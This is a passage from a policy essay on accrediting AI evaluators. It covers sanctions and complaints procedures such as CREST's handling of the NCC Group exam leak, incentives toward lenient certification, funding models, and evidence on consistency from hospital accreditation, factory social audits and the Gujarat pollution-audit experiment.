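- suspension, where the member may not use the mark until it has fixed the problem;
- delisting, after which the body can sue a former member that goes on using its logo;
- publicity, which the body can add to any of the others.

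Kalkar and colleagues sketch a scheme of this kind for IVOs. Reviewers would classify each report they check as accepted, accepted with corrections, or materially deficient. An evaluator would get a deadline for fixing minor problems, and would have to pay for new analysis or testing if its conclusions lacked support. After serious or repeated failures, it could not take new work while the overseer reconsidered its designation. Small penalties are useful because a body that can only expel members will tend to leave most violations unpunished.

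Older professions work similarly. At the Institution of Structural Engineers, one committee can issue a warning or a reprimand, and a disciplinary board can suspend a member for up to five years or expel them permanently.

Publicity probably matters more than the formal penalty, since a suspension that nobody hears about does a firm little harm. UKAS's public web page *Organisations under sanction* names each organisation, its town, the standard concerned and the date, and separately lists the suspensions UKAS has imposed. A bank can quickly check it before hiring a laboratory.

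Private bodies have less power to find out what happened. The CIPD, the British professional body for human resources staff, has no statutory powers and cannot compel witnesses, according to its *Guidance for complainants*. Its most severe sanction is removing a member, according to its *Guidance for members*. Between July 2024 and June 2025, the CIPD received 246 complaint enquiries, of which 91 concerned its members. It concluded six investigations, had 14 still running, and took no case to a full conduct hearing.

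These figures do not show that the CIPD is lenient, because many of the enquiries were about employment disputes that its code doesn't cover. Low numbers of complaints are hard to interpret. Complaints at the Institution of Structural Engineers concern about 0.1 per cent of members a year, possibly because the engineers are good. But a building's owner can see a crack in a beam, while a bank may never find out that its evaluator missed a flaw in its chatbot. An AI accreditor could therefore receive almost no complaints while its members did poor work. It would have to open most cases itself, using the checks on past reports and the blind tests described earlier.

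### How CREST handles a complaint

Among AI accreditors, CREST has published the most detailed complaints procedure. Under its *Complaints Handling Process* (2025), a client first tries to settle the complaint with the member firm. If that fails, the client writes to CREST, which replies within three working days and asks both sides to agree to the process. CREST's head of governance and legal affairs then investigates, overseen by the chief executive. They compare the firm's conduct with CREST's code of conduct and with what the firm wrote in its application. CREST's *Company Complaints Handing Process* describes the code as binding and enforceable, and members sign it every year.

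CREST can demand documents and interview the firm's staff, remotely or on a visit arranged in advance. It sends the firm its initial view, the firm responds with evidence, and the two agree on actions and dates. CREST may ask outside experts to review its recommendations, but the client and the firm must both approve the experts. CREST expects to deal with the substance of most complaints within eight weeks.

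The procedure is fair to the accused firm, but may protect it too much. CREST needs the firm's agreement both to the process it proposes at the start and to the remedies it proposes at the end. If either side goes to court, CREST is unlikely to decide anything until the case is over, so a firm with good lawyers might be able to delay a decision for years.

Only clients, potential clients and CREST itself can bring a complaint against a CREST member. A bank customer whose account details leaked from a chatbot that a member had tested could not file one, nor could a tester who saw her manager delete a finding. Either could write to CREST, which could decide whether to take up the case.

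CREST keeps the details confidential, and council members who hear about a proposed expulsion must sign a separate confidentiality agreement. It reserves the right to tell "appropriate third parties" when it removes a member. A firm facing suspension or removal can appeal to CREST's International Council, and the managers who made the original decision take no part in the appeal. CREST's *Conflict of Interest Policy* (2026) defines a council as a body that representatives of the member companies elect, so members have a say in who hears a fellow member's final appeal. Elected council members understand the work and want the accreditation to stay respected, but they may also be lenient because they could face discipline themselves.

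### The leaked examination notes

In August 2020, files appeared on GitHub and Dropbox that seemed to help candidates cheat in two of CREST's examinations for penetration testers. Some carried the branding of NCC Group, a large British security company and CREST member. The chair of CREST's British arm, a director at NCC Group, withdrew from the case.

Muncaster's *CREST Concludes Investigation and Responds to NCC Group Exam Leak Scandal* reports that CREST hired an investigator with no previous connection to CREST, NCC Group or the security industry. He examined about 400 files, found 25 of concern, interviewed 22 people in confidence and had NCC Group's training material reviewed. A panel from CREST's member-elected executive then considered his report and made recommendations. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also took part.

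After a year-long investigation, CREST concluded that on two occasions between 2012 and 2014 some NCC Group employees and candidates had broken its code and their confidentiality agreements. One employee had discussed the examinations improperly, and someone else had written notes based on them. CREST held NCC Group "vicariously responsible" as their employer. It decided that the case did not reach the minimum threshold for expulsion and instead imposed new security and process requirements, which NCC Group (2021) accepted in full.

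The penalty seems reasonable on these facts. The breaches were at least six years old when they came to light, and CREST found no evidence that the company had known about them. PortSwigger's *CREST investigation holds NCC Group responsible amid cheating scandal* reports that there was also no sign that the company's candidates had gained an advantage, though nobody established who had posted the files. CREST also accepted some of the blame. Vumetric's *Slap on wrist for NCC Group over CREST exam-cheating scandal* (2021) reports that CREST admitted its confidentiality agreements had confused people about how they could prepare, and promised to rewrite them. Members would also have to make declarations about their training material.

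But outsiders had to take much of this on trust. CREST published a final statement and a report, but had announced in May 2021 that it would keep the investigator's own report confidential because people had given him information in confidence. The decision angered many in the industry, according to Vumetric's *We'd love to report on the outcome of the CREST exam cheatsheet* (2021). One security professional, speaking anonymously for fear of reprisals, said he could not imagine CREST ejecting NCC Group, one of its biggest backers, whatever it found.

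His suspicion may be unfair, but we can't tell from this case, since a strict body and a timid one could both have stopped short of expulsion. Ian Glover, then CREST's president, replied to such doubts that every member paid the same fee regardless of size, a rule CREST had adopted when it was founded to avoid conflicts of interest. That was a good answer in 2021, but CREST's fees now vary by member, so the safeguard seems to have weakened.

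### The price of an expulsion

An accreditor's temptation to look away is easy to put into numbers. Suppose it has 20 members that each pay $10,000 a year, so its income is $200,000, and it learns that one of them has been approving unsafe chatbots. If it expels the firm, two others leave with it, and the body loses $30,000. If it does nothing and the story comes out, every member leaves and it loses the whole $200,000. Call the chance of such a scandal *p*. Doing nothing costs the body *p* × $200,000 on average, so expulsion pays only if

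*p* × 200,000 > 30,000, or *p* > 15 per cent.

A body that cared only about its income would therefore keep a member whose failings had a one-in-ten chance of becoming public. How high that chance must be before the body would expel a member depends on who the member is and where the other members could go if they left.

| Situation | Cost of expulsion | Expulsion pays if the chance of a scandal exceeds |
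|---|---|---|
| Two members follow the offender out | $30,000 | 15% |
| The offender pays $50,000 of the $200,000, and two members paying $10,000 follow | $70,000 | 35% |
| A rival accreditor tempts five members to follow instead of two | $60,000 | 30% |
| A scandal would cost only half the body's income | $30,000 | 30% |

The second row shows why Glover's equal fees were sensible. The figures also assume that expulsion removes all risk of a scandal, which is optimistic, because announcing an expulsion reveals that the body had been vouching for a bad firm.

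Suspension costs the body less than expulsion. Suppose that suspending the firm for six months costs the body $5,000 in fees, drives no other firms away and halves the chance of a scandal. Suspension is then better than doing nothing when *p* is above 5 per cent, and expulsion is better than suspension only when *p* is above 25 per cent. A body with both penalties would act against more members than one that could only expel, but it would expel fewer. For example, it would suspend a firm with a 20 per cent chance of causing a scandal, while a body that could only expel would expel that firm.

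These sums leave out losses to the people who rely on the mark. If a scandal would also cost clients $1 million, a body that counted their losses as its own would expel at 2.5 per cent. Most accreditors surely care about more than income, and their staff would be ashamed to shelter a dishonest firm. But the financial incentive favours leniency, most strongly when the body is young and has few members. An accreditor could commit itself to discipline by publishing in advance which failures, such as inventing a test result, lead to automatic removal, and by letting people from outside the trade decide the other cases.

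### Shopping for a friendly certifier

The departures in the example are more likely if the members can join another accreditor. Evaluators can choose between accreditors, just as developers can choose between evaluators, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues' worry about a race to the bottom applies to both choices.

The economists Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole analysed this kind of choice in *A Model of Forum Shopping* (2006). In their model, a seller wants users to adopt a product whose value they can't judge. A certifier learns its value and decides whether to endorse it. Certifiers differ in how much weight they give to the seller's interests, and users know this. The seller picks the friendliest certifier whose endorsement will still persuade users.

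Suppose a developer's chatbots are worth anything from −$150,000 to $50,000 to a bank, with every value equally likely. The average chatbot would lose the bank $50,000, so the bank will not buy one without an endorsement. A strict evaluator would pass only those worth more than zero, which is a quarter of them. A lenient one might pass all those worth more than −$50,000, which is half of them. The chatbots that pass the lenient test are worth zero on average, so the bank is just willing to buy, and the developer hires the lenient evaluator. Half of the chatbots it passes will make the bank worse off.

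One of Lerner and Tirole's main results is that the stronger a seller's product looks, the friendlier the certifier the seller can use. If a developer with a better reputation has chatbots worth between −$120,000 and $80,000, the bank will trust an evaluator that passes everything above −$80,000. The AI companies that the public already trusts would then face the least pressure to hire a strict evaluator.

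Accreditation could help by setting a minimum standard. If the accreditor expelled any evaluator that passed chatbots that would lose the bank more than $10,000, 30 per cent of the first developer's chatbots would pass, and only one in six of those would harm the bank. Without expulsions, accreditation could make things worse. Users in the model know how friendly each certifier is, but a bank that sees the same logo on strict and lenient evaluators may assume that they are equally strict.

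Evaluators could likewise shop among accreditors. A firm that lost its CREST accreditation could apply to Singapore's programme. The AI Verify Foundation checks applicants' good standing and might well refuse the firm if it knew about the removal. Accreditors could agree to share the names of firms they expel and to refuse those firms for a fixed period.

### Credit ratings and the argument over IVOs

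The most expensive failure of paid certifiers came before the financial crisis of 2008. Banks bundled home loans into securities and paid credit-rating agencies to grade them. The highest grade, AAA, meant the agency thought a security was very safe. Scholl recounts in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that if an agency's employee thought a bundle did not deserve an AAA rating, the bank would go to a more compliant competitor. When house prices fell, many of the top-rated securities turned out to be bad.

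Keller Scholl, a policy analyst who studied the economics of AI, was replying to Andrew Freedman of Fathom. Both wrote in Transformer, an online publication about AI. Freedman had argued that IVOs working to government-defined standards could "insulate the facts" from the "coercive choices" of politics, such as how much risk to accept. Under Fathom's plan, the state would set outcomes and could revoke the licence of an IVO that failed to secure them.

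Scholl thinks this insulation is fanciful. He notes that vaccines are safe, yet the facts have not kept them out of politics. His main objection is about incentives. The government had certified the rating agencies too, and leniency still made business sense for them. Any penalty would come a decade or so later and would never threaten the firm's survival, whereas an agency that refused to be lenient would lose market share at once. He expects IVOs to do the minimum that the government requires and to compete on speed and cost. Customers may not object, because some buyers of AI would take light checks as a sign that the supplier focuses on features, and much of the harm would fall on other people.

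He also notes that under Fathom's plan, an IVO can penalize a client only by dropping it, which means losing the client's fee. An earlier version of the idea, by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic, let a private regulator impose meaningful penalties on the AI companies it supervised. The IVO faces the same dilemma as the accreditor in the expulsion example, but in a worse form, since it may have three clients instead of 20 members.

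Whether the comparison with rating agencies holds depends on how quickly a bad verification comes to light. If an IVO approves a bank's chatbot and the chatbot starts to reveal account details, customers will complain within weeks and the state can act against the IVO, so losing Freedman's licence would be a real threat. If an IVO approves a new model that could help somebody build a weapon, nothing may go wrong for years, and revoking the licence afterwards would do little good. Scholl's argument seems right for risks like the weapon and too pessimistic for risks like the chatbot.

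Even a state may hesitate to threaten a firm with closure. Customers deserted the accounting firm Arthur Andersen after its client Enron, an energy company, collapsed, but Scholl argues that governments have since chosen not to put large accounting firms out of business because so few remain. The accountants of FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, faced a fine of just $745,000. The world has so few AI evaluators, with perhaps two or three able to test a model's knowledge of biology, that an accreditor would be similarly reluctant.

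### A rating firm writes the rules for rating

A trade can also avoid discipline by writing a standard that its members will never fail. In May 2026 AIQA, a Chicago company that scores how well other companies govern their use of AI, published "The Chicago Principles for Independent AI Assurance". AIQA's *Six Principles Define What Makes AI Governance Assurance Worthy of Public Trust* (2026) lists them as independent, measurable, auditable, comparable, continuously updated and accountable.

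The principles are sensible, and most would fit into the standards already discussed, but two of them suit the author's product rather well. "Comparable" requires assurance to produce scores on a consistent scale, and "measurable" rules out opinion and "narrative attestation". AIQA sells a numerical score built from 250 data points. METR's investigation of OpenAI's security incident produced a written account with no score, so it would have difficulty meeting the principles however good it was.

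AIQA's chairman, James Malackowski, said that the Chicago Principles "are not AIQA's competitive moat" and should apply to any provider, including AIQA's competitors. The company claims no ownership of them. That is to its credit, and someone has to write the first draft of a standard, as evaluators did with AEF-1. But AIQA named nobody who could find a provider in breach, so at present a firm's compliance rests on its own declaration. The company says the principles are grounded in established practice in several fields, including credit rating.

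### What legal power adds

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after Enron, because the accounting profession had failed to police itself. Firms that audit companies listed in the United States must register with the board, which sets standards, inspects the firms' work and can fine or bar them. A firm that leaves in protest can no longer sell these audits. Kalkar and colleagues explain that listed companies and broker-dealers must pay fees to support the board, and face legal action if they don't. Because the board doesn't rely on its members' subscriptions, the $30,000 in the expulsion example would no longer be part of the calculation.

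*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. It would be a non-profit, so that it could pay more than the government and move faster than an agency, but the government would have final approval of its standards. The body would accredit auditors, track the quality of their work, revoke credentials, and fine auditors or refer serious cases to the authorities. It might have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access the first auditor had. Several governments could appoint and remove board members, and a good share of the board would come from outside both AI and auditing. These measures, along with funding from varied sources, are meant to stop the industry or a single government from capturing the body.

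Staff of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Fathom are among the paper's many authors, so the body would oversee some of the people who helped propose it. The authors accept that the necessary laws may take time, and until then they would rely on pressure from customers, investors and insurers. To support this pressure, public reports at least every quarter would show how many good audits the field can produce and whether different auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. The authors expect this pressure to stop working eventually.

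The paper also suggests that lawmakers could protect evaluators from lawsuits over honest but damaging reports, on condition that they follow established best practice. An evaluator has far less money than an AI company, and such a lawsuit could ruin it. If the condition included accreditation, expulsion would be a much greater threat, because the firm would lose its legal protection as well as the accreditation logo.

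The PCAOB's record is a useful check on expectations. Its staff reported that in 46 per cent of the audits they inspected in 2023, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The figure for 2024 was 39 per cent, and about 20 per cent at the four largest firms. Inspectors choose many audits because they look risky, so the rate across all audits is probably lower, and a deficient audit does not mean that the company's accounts were wrong. Even so, these rates are high for a profession that has had a powerful inspector for two decades. No accreditor of AI evaluators has yet published comparable figures.

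Legal power is vulnerable because a legislature can take it back. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the board and moved its duties to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal agency that supervises it. The Senate dropped the provision, and Kalkar and colleagues still used the board as a model in November 2026.

Britain's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), has such powers but ends most cases with a correction. In one year's figures, published in 2021, it imposed £16.7 million in financial sanctions before settlement discounts and had 49 investigations under way. Of the 58 cases it resolved or closed, it dealt with 48 through "constructive engagement", which means persuading the auditor to put things right, and only one went to a tribunal. CREST's case with NCC Group also ended with a correction, but an auditor who refuses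 to cooperate with the FRC knows it may face a large fine.

### Separating who pays from who evaluates

Even an overseer with legal power would struggle if every evaluator depended on the goodwill of the company it was assessing. Several proposals therefore put a fund between evaluators and the companies they assess.

Kalkar and colleagues propose a law requiring AI companies to pay an administrator, which would assign the work to evaluators and pay them for it. An overseer, governed separately from the administrator, would decide which evaluators qualify. Neither companies nor evaluators would help govern the administrator. A company could object to an evaluator that had a documented conflict of interest or lacked a necessary skill, but could not choose its own. The administrator would pay the evaluator at agreed stages of the work, regardless of the findings, with no bonus for finding more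 failures.

The arrangement also provides a penalty that private accreditors lack. The administrator would check each evaluator's past quality reviews before assigning new work, so a careless firm would get fewer jobs, with no need for a hearing or press release, long before anyone considered expelling it.

Reformers of the rating agencies discussed assigning agencies to securities at random, which would have ended ratings shopping. But Scholl notes that random assignment also removes an agency's reason to be better than its rivals. The same difficulty applies to IVOs, because competition between them to advance the science of testing is supposed to be the main attraction of Fathom's model. Kalkar and colleagues have a partial answer, in which evaluators would bid for each job with a written plan and the administrator would compare costs only among the plans that met its technical requirements.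 Evaluators would still compete, but for the administrator's approval. This works if the administrator can tell a good plan from a bad one, which is again the problem of the second premise.

A voluntary fund would be easier to start. In Tech Policy Press in 2025, Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie suggested that each leading company contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimated that each would pay $10 million to $50 million, about what large listed companies pay for a financial audit. An independent non-profit would run the fund, choose the assessors and rotate them. Assessors would have a protected channel for reporting interference.

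The proposal calls for the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, to provide the initial funding, and any company could stop paying after a report it disliked. Kalkar and colleagues see the same flaw in the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about content on its platforms. Meta placed $130 million in an irrevocable trust, which protected the board well for the six years the money was meant to cover, but the board relies on Meta for more funding. Only a compulsory levy entirely removes the threat of companies withholding money. Researchers have tested a form of central payment for pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, with encouraging results.

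A fund would not create more evaluators. If only two organisations could test a model for dangerous biological capabilities and one deserved expulsion, the overseer would have to leave all the work to the other or let the offender continue under supervision. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests training academic researchers as auditors, since many already have the technical skills and could use the income. With a larger pool, the overseer could more easily expel any one auditor.

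## Whether accredited providers deliver consistent quality

Even if an accrediting body meets all four premises (a sound standard, competent checks, willing members and a readiness to expel them), its members could still give clients very different results. Whether accreditation leads to "consistent quality" depends partly on what the phrase means, which a short calculation can make exact, and partly on evidence. There is little evidence from AI evaluation so far, but researchers have measured the results of accredited hospitals, certified companies, factory inspectors and pollution auditors.

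### Two sources of scatter

Suppose several accredited firms test a bank's chatbot that contains 100 known faults. A firm that repeated its test might find 70 faults one week and 73 or 68 the next, because the chatbot's answers and the testers' performance vary. The firms' long-run averages will also differ, since some firms have better methods of attack or spend more time. Suppose the standard deviation (the usual measure of scatter) is 3 faults for one firm's repeated tests and 8 faults for the firms' long-run averages, which have a mean of 70.

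A bank that picks one accredited firm at random faces both sources of scatter. If they are independent, their squares add up:

combined scatter = √(3² + 8²) = √73 ≈ 8.5 points

"Consistent" could mean that each firm gets similar results when it repeats an evaluation, or that different firms get similar results. A client usually needs both. The squares of these two sources of variation add up, so the larger one dominates the total. Halving every firm's own scatter would reduce the combined spread only to 8.1 points, while halving the differences between firms would reduce it to 5.

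Differences between accredited firms matter most when a client compares reports. Suppose two suppliers each offer the bank a chatbot with 100 faults, and each has hired a different accredited firm. If results follow a bell curve, one report will list at least ten more faults than the other about 41 per cent of the time. If the same firm tested both, a gap that large would appear only about 2 per cent of the time. The bank should ask one firm to test both chatbots.

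If the bank has only one chatbot to judge, it would do better to hire four firms once each than one firm four times, because the average result would have a scatter of about 4.3 points instead of 8.1.

Accredited firms can agree with each other and still be wrong. If every firm relied on the same old list of jailbreak prompts, each might find only about 40 of a system's 100 faults, and a bank that saw five matching reports would feel reassured even though each firm had missed about 60.

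### What a minimum standard can do

A minimum standard keeps out the worst providers. With the figures above, an accreditor that could measure each firm's long-run average exactly, and turned away any firm averaging fewer than 60 of the 100 faults, would reject about 11 per cent of firms. The averages of the rest would still have a standard deviation of 6.7 points, so the combined scatter would fall only from 8.5 to 7.3. Turning away the worse half of the field would still leave a combined scatter of 5.7. Real accreditors measure firms much less exactly, so they would probably reduce the scatter by less.

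Such a minimum standard is still worth having, because the bank that would otherwise have hired a firm that finds 45 faults probably needs help the most. But the standard gives clients no reason to treat two accredited firms as interchangeable.

An accreditor that wanted uniformity would have to prescribe methods so that every firm ran much the same tests, and a second firm's evaluation may then add almost nothing to the first. Two firms that each find 70 per cent of the faults by unrelated methods will find about 91 per cent between them. For a routine question, such as whether a chatbot reveals account numbers, a bank may prefer uniformity so that it can compare suppliers. When evaluators are looking for dangers that nobody has listed yet, they should use different methods.

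### Why skilled teams get different results from the same model

The national AI institutes have come closest to measuring consistency in AI evaluation, through joint exercises in which several teams test the same models. In the first exercise, in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model, on general academic knowledge, made-up answers and ability in several languages. Differences between commercial testers are likely to be larger than those between the institutes, which had public money and some of the best evaluators available, and were not paid by the developer.

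The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has since drawn on its member institutes' work to write testing guidance. The guidance covers choices that can make two teams' results differ, including how they grade answers. It advises evaluators to check automatic graders for bias and calibration, because a lenient grader inflates scores.

Other choices, such as the prompts and generation settings, affect the answers themselves. A team can improve its prompts over many attempts, but it may then overfit, tuning them so closely to the test questions that the score exaggerates what the model can do elsewhere. With agents, teams must also choose the scaffolding (the software that gives a model tools and manages its work) and the sandbox (the closed environment in which it runs).

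Two careful teams can report very different figures for the same model without either making a mistake. Suppose a model completes a hacking task 30 per cent of the time on each attempt. A team that allows one attempt will report a success rate of about 30 per cent, while a team that allows three and counts any success will report about 66 per cent, if the attempts are independent. The first figure is useful to a client who wants to know how reliable the model is, and the second to a client worried about an attacker who can keep trying. A standard could remove much of this apparent disagreement by requiring evaluators to state the number of attempts.

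Quality also varies with providers' budgets. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises advice from the French institute, INESIA, that evaluators with limited resources should first work out which decision their work will inform, then run light tests, and test further only if these produce a signal. This is sensible, but a firm with three days may stop at the light tests and report no signal where a firm with three weeks would have found one. INESIA also wants evaluators to state their limitations, which would at least warn the reader. The network has left open whether cheaper versions of an evaluation count as good practice.

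UK AISI expects agreement on these points to make evaluations more comparable. That prediction is plausible, but nobody can infer from the guidance how much two accredited firms' evaluations of the same bank chatbot would differ.

### Too early for results from the AI schemes

Singapore's programme for accrediting AI testers and CREST's accreditation for testing AI systems are only months old. Neither has yet produced outcome data that clients could rely on to judge whether accredited providers deliver consistent quality.

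Getting good data may also take a long time, because the schemes are so small. If an experimenter gave the chatbot with 100 faults to accredited and unaccredited firms, and the combined scatter was 8.5 points, she would need about 46 firms in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of 5 faults. With only five firms in each group, the difference would have to be about 15 faults for the same chance of detection. A small scheme could therefore make a worthwhile improvement that such an experiment would be unlikely to detect.

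She could learn more by giving each firm several different chatbots to test, which would average out the variation in each firm's results. But that variation is the smaller part of the problem, so she would still need many more firms than Singapore has accredited.

### Hospitals and laboratories

Hospital accreditation has a much longer record. An American hospital that treats patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, can meet the programme's safety conditions through private accreditation or inspection by a state agency. *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) compared the two routes. It covered more than 4.2 million patients and 4,400 hospitals, of which 3,337 were accredited and 1,063 underwent state review between 2014 and 2017.

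Among patients with one of 15 common medical conditions, 10.2 per cent died within 30 days at accredited hospitals and 10.6 per cent at other hospitals, a difference that did not meet the researchers' threshold for statistical significance. Readmissions within 30 days were clearly lower at accredited hospitals, but only by 0.8 percentage points (22.4 against 23.2 per cent). *Patient Outcomes No Better For Joint Commission–Accredited Hospitals Than Peers* (Commins, 2018) also reports that hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission, the largest accreditor, did no better than those accredited by lesser-known private organisations.

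Lam and colleagues compared accredited hospitals with unaccredited ones that state inspectors had examined, so their findings do not show that checking hospitals is useless. They do suggest that prestigious private accreditation adds little where a competent public inspection already exists, which matters for states that plan to recognise AI evaluators themselves.

Pellegrini (2019), in *Study on value of accreditation falls flat on methodology, patient focus*, objected that researchers should measure the outcomes that accreditation is designed to improve. He cited a count of 170 studies of accreditation or certification, of which 135 were favourable, 22 neutral, 9 mixed and 4 negative. His objection is fair, because an accreditor that checks hand-washing should not be judged on deaths from heart failure. The count is weaker evidence, because hospitals and accreditors have more reason to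 publish good news than bad, and a tally gives a small study with a tiny benefit the same weight as a large one that found no benefit.

*Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at US hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared Medicare patients admitted during the week of an unannounced Joint Commission inspection with those admitted up to three weeks before or after it. The study covered 1,984 hospitals inspected between 2008 and 2012. Patients admitted during the inspection week had a 30-day death rate about 0.1 percentage points lower, and about 0.4 points lower at major teaching hospitals.

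The staff and the accreditation were the same in all seven weeks, so the most likely explanation is that people took more care while inspectors were in the building. The effect is small, but across a large hospital system even 0.1 percentage points amounts to many lives. The effect also suggests that a hospital's quality varies from week to week, which its certificate cannot reflect.

Accreditation has drawbacks as well as these benefits. *Association between hospital accrediting agencies and hospital outcomes of care*, which compares hospitals with different private accreditors, points to the time and money that doctors, nurses and administrators spend on accreditation paperwork.

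Laboratories should be a closer comparison with AI testers because both sell measurements. The two lead studies described earlier found that accredited or certified laboratories did noticeably worse on disguised samples than on open ones. This shows that accredited laboratories can be inconsistent, but neither study included unaccredited laboratories, so we can't tell from them whether those are worse.

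### Companies with quality certificates

The results for ISO 9001, a voluntary international standard for quality management systems, are more encouraging. Companies pay an outside certifier to audit them against it. Levine and Toffel's *Quality Management and Job Quality* (2010) followed nearly 1,000 Californian companies, matching those that adopted the standard with similar ones that did not.

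Companies that adopted an ISO 9000 standard were far less likely to go out of business. Among the companies that survived, adopters' sales, employment, payroll and average earnings grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not. An earlier study, *The Financial Impact of ISO 9000 Certification in the US* (2005), found that companies' financial performance improved more than that of comparable companies after their first certification. The timing and size of the gains depended on the comparison group, but three years after certification the improvement was highly statistically significant with every group.

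These are good results for a voluntary scheme, and they fit the finding that factories with ISO 14001 certificates spent less time out of compliance with clean air laws. They do not show that the certificate made anyone's products better. A manager who expects to grow may seek a certificate to win larger customers, and matching on past size or profits cannot fully account for her plans. If large customers buy only from certified suppliers, a certificate will also raise a supplier's sales even if its work stays the same.

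The second possibility is nearly as attractive as the first to an AI tester deciding whether to apply, but the two are quite different for the tester's clients. A bank, for example, wants to know whether certified firms find more faults, which sales and survival figures don't measure.

### Inspectors who work for the same firm

Clothing and electronics brands pay inspectors, often called social auditors, to check whether their suppliers' factories are safe and treat workers lawfully. In 2012, a fire killed hundreds of workers at a factory in Pakistan, weeks after auditors had certified that it met SA8000, a respected standard for working conditions. Locked emergency exits and barred windows, which the standard forbids, trapped some of them.

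Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, studied 16,795 inspections of 5,819 factories in 66 countries from 2004 to 2009, all carried out by one of the world's largest social auditing companies. They counted violations only in categories that the company's auditors interpret in the same way everywhere, such as child labour and blocked fire exits. Auditors recorded each item as yes or no. The study compared inspections of the same factory by different teams, adjusting for the year, the number of auditors and other conditions.

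The average inspection recorded 6.5 violations, but the number depended on who came and who paid:

- a team with someone who had inspected the factory before recorded 4 per cent fewer;
- an inspection that the factory or its agent paid for recorded 8 per cent fewer than one the buyer paid for;
- all-female teams recorded about 6 per cent more than all-male teams, and mixed teams about 7 per cent more;
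- each extra course in auditing skills that the best-trained member had taken added about 0.14 violations, so seven courses added about one;
- more experienced teams recorded more violations, though the gain shrank as experience grew.

Each effect is modest, but they can combine. In the researchers' model, an all-male team with a returning member, paid by the factory, would record about 17 per cent fewer violations than a mixed team of newcomers paid by the buyer (about 5.4 instead of 6.5). Both teams would work for the same company, with the same checklist and brand name, so an accreditor that examined the company would have had to give them the same mark.

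The researchers found no sign that postgraduate degrees or training in a particular certification scheme's standards changed the number of violations. Courses in practical skills, such as spotting a falsified payroll, did. If AI testing is similar, a certifier of individual evaluators should ask for evidence that they can find faults, and give less weight to whether they have studied the standard.

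Nobody independently checked the factories in the study, so a team that recorded more violations may have been more perceptive, or merely stricter about trivial ones. The company assigned auditors mainly by language and availability, which makes it less likely that certain teams got the worst factories, but the assignment was not random. A client would still care about the differences, whichever team was right.

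One result is more favourable to voluntary inspection. On average, inspectors recorded nearly one fewer violation at a factory's second inspection than at its first, and 2.8 fewer at its fourth. Factories were probably fixing some of the problems, though they may also have learned what inspectors look for.

Short and colleagues recommend rotating inspectors and choosing teams more carefully. They found that auditing companies seldom considered anything beyond practical matters such as language and availability when choosing teams, and that few clients tried to influence the choice. They also propose treating indistinguishable reports from different teams as a sign of a dependable auditing firm. An AI accreditor could test for this by having two teams from one firm examine the same system separately.

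### The Gujarat experiment

The strongest evidence on certified auditors comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential to pollute have had to submit an annual environmental audit. Each plant hires and pays a private audit firm, whose staff visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and report to the plant and the state regulator.

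On paper, the scheme had most of the safeguards that advocates of accreditation want. Audit teams needed a new certificate from the regulator every two years. Each team had to include four members with relevant degrees, at least two of them with a year's experience. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. The regulator could decertify auditors whose reports were inaccurate.

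Regulators, auditors and plant operators agreed that the audit reports were unreliable. In interviews, auditors and plant operators said that a plant could buy a report for 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, about $200 to $300. The average price was about 24,000 rupees, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors were probably inventing readings.

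Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, chose about half at random, and changed four things for those plants over two years, starting in 2009:

- the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice;
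- a central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit;
- staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to recheck a random 20 per cent of readings, usually within a couple of weeks, measuring the same pollutants at the same places;
- in the second year, pay depended on accuracy, so the half of auditors whose readings best matched the rechecks earned 52,500 rupees an audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

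The other plants stayed under the old system. Towards the end of the second year, the researchers had the engineering colleges recheck a sample of these plants too, to compare auditors' honesty under the two systems.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants met the limit for suspended particles, a common air pollutant, but rechecks found that 59 per cent exceeded it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the rechecks. Across all the pollutants, about 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

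These auditors' results were remarkably similar because many auditors were reporting the number the plants wanted. A client who judged the auditors by this consistency would have thought them excellent.

The new arrangement cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent, from 29 percentage points to about 5. It also removed nearly 70 per cent of the average understatement of pollution. Some auditors apparently kept understating pollution, since 39 per cent of the auditors' particle readings still fell just below the limit, against 14 per cent in the rechecks.

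The most important finding for accreditation comes from the 15 of 34 audit firms that worked under both systems in the second year. Within the same firm, reports were 18 percentage points less likely to show a pollutant within the limit at plants under the new arrangement, so the improvement did not come from attracting better firms. Certified firms were considerably more honest when the plant could not choose, pay or dismiss them and when somebody might check their readings. Readers could not have used a firm's certification to tell which of its reports to believe.

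About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at 408 plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new arrangement, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. The largest reductions were at the dirtiest plants, which is consistent with the regulator saving its harshest penalties for them. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be chance. Part of the estimated fall in pollution comes from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the most extreme 1 per cent of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations.

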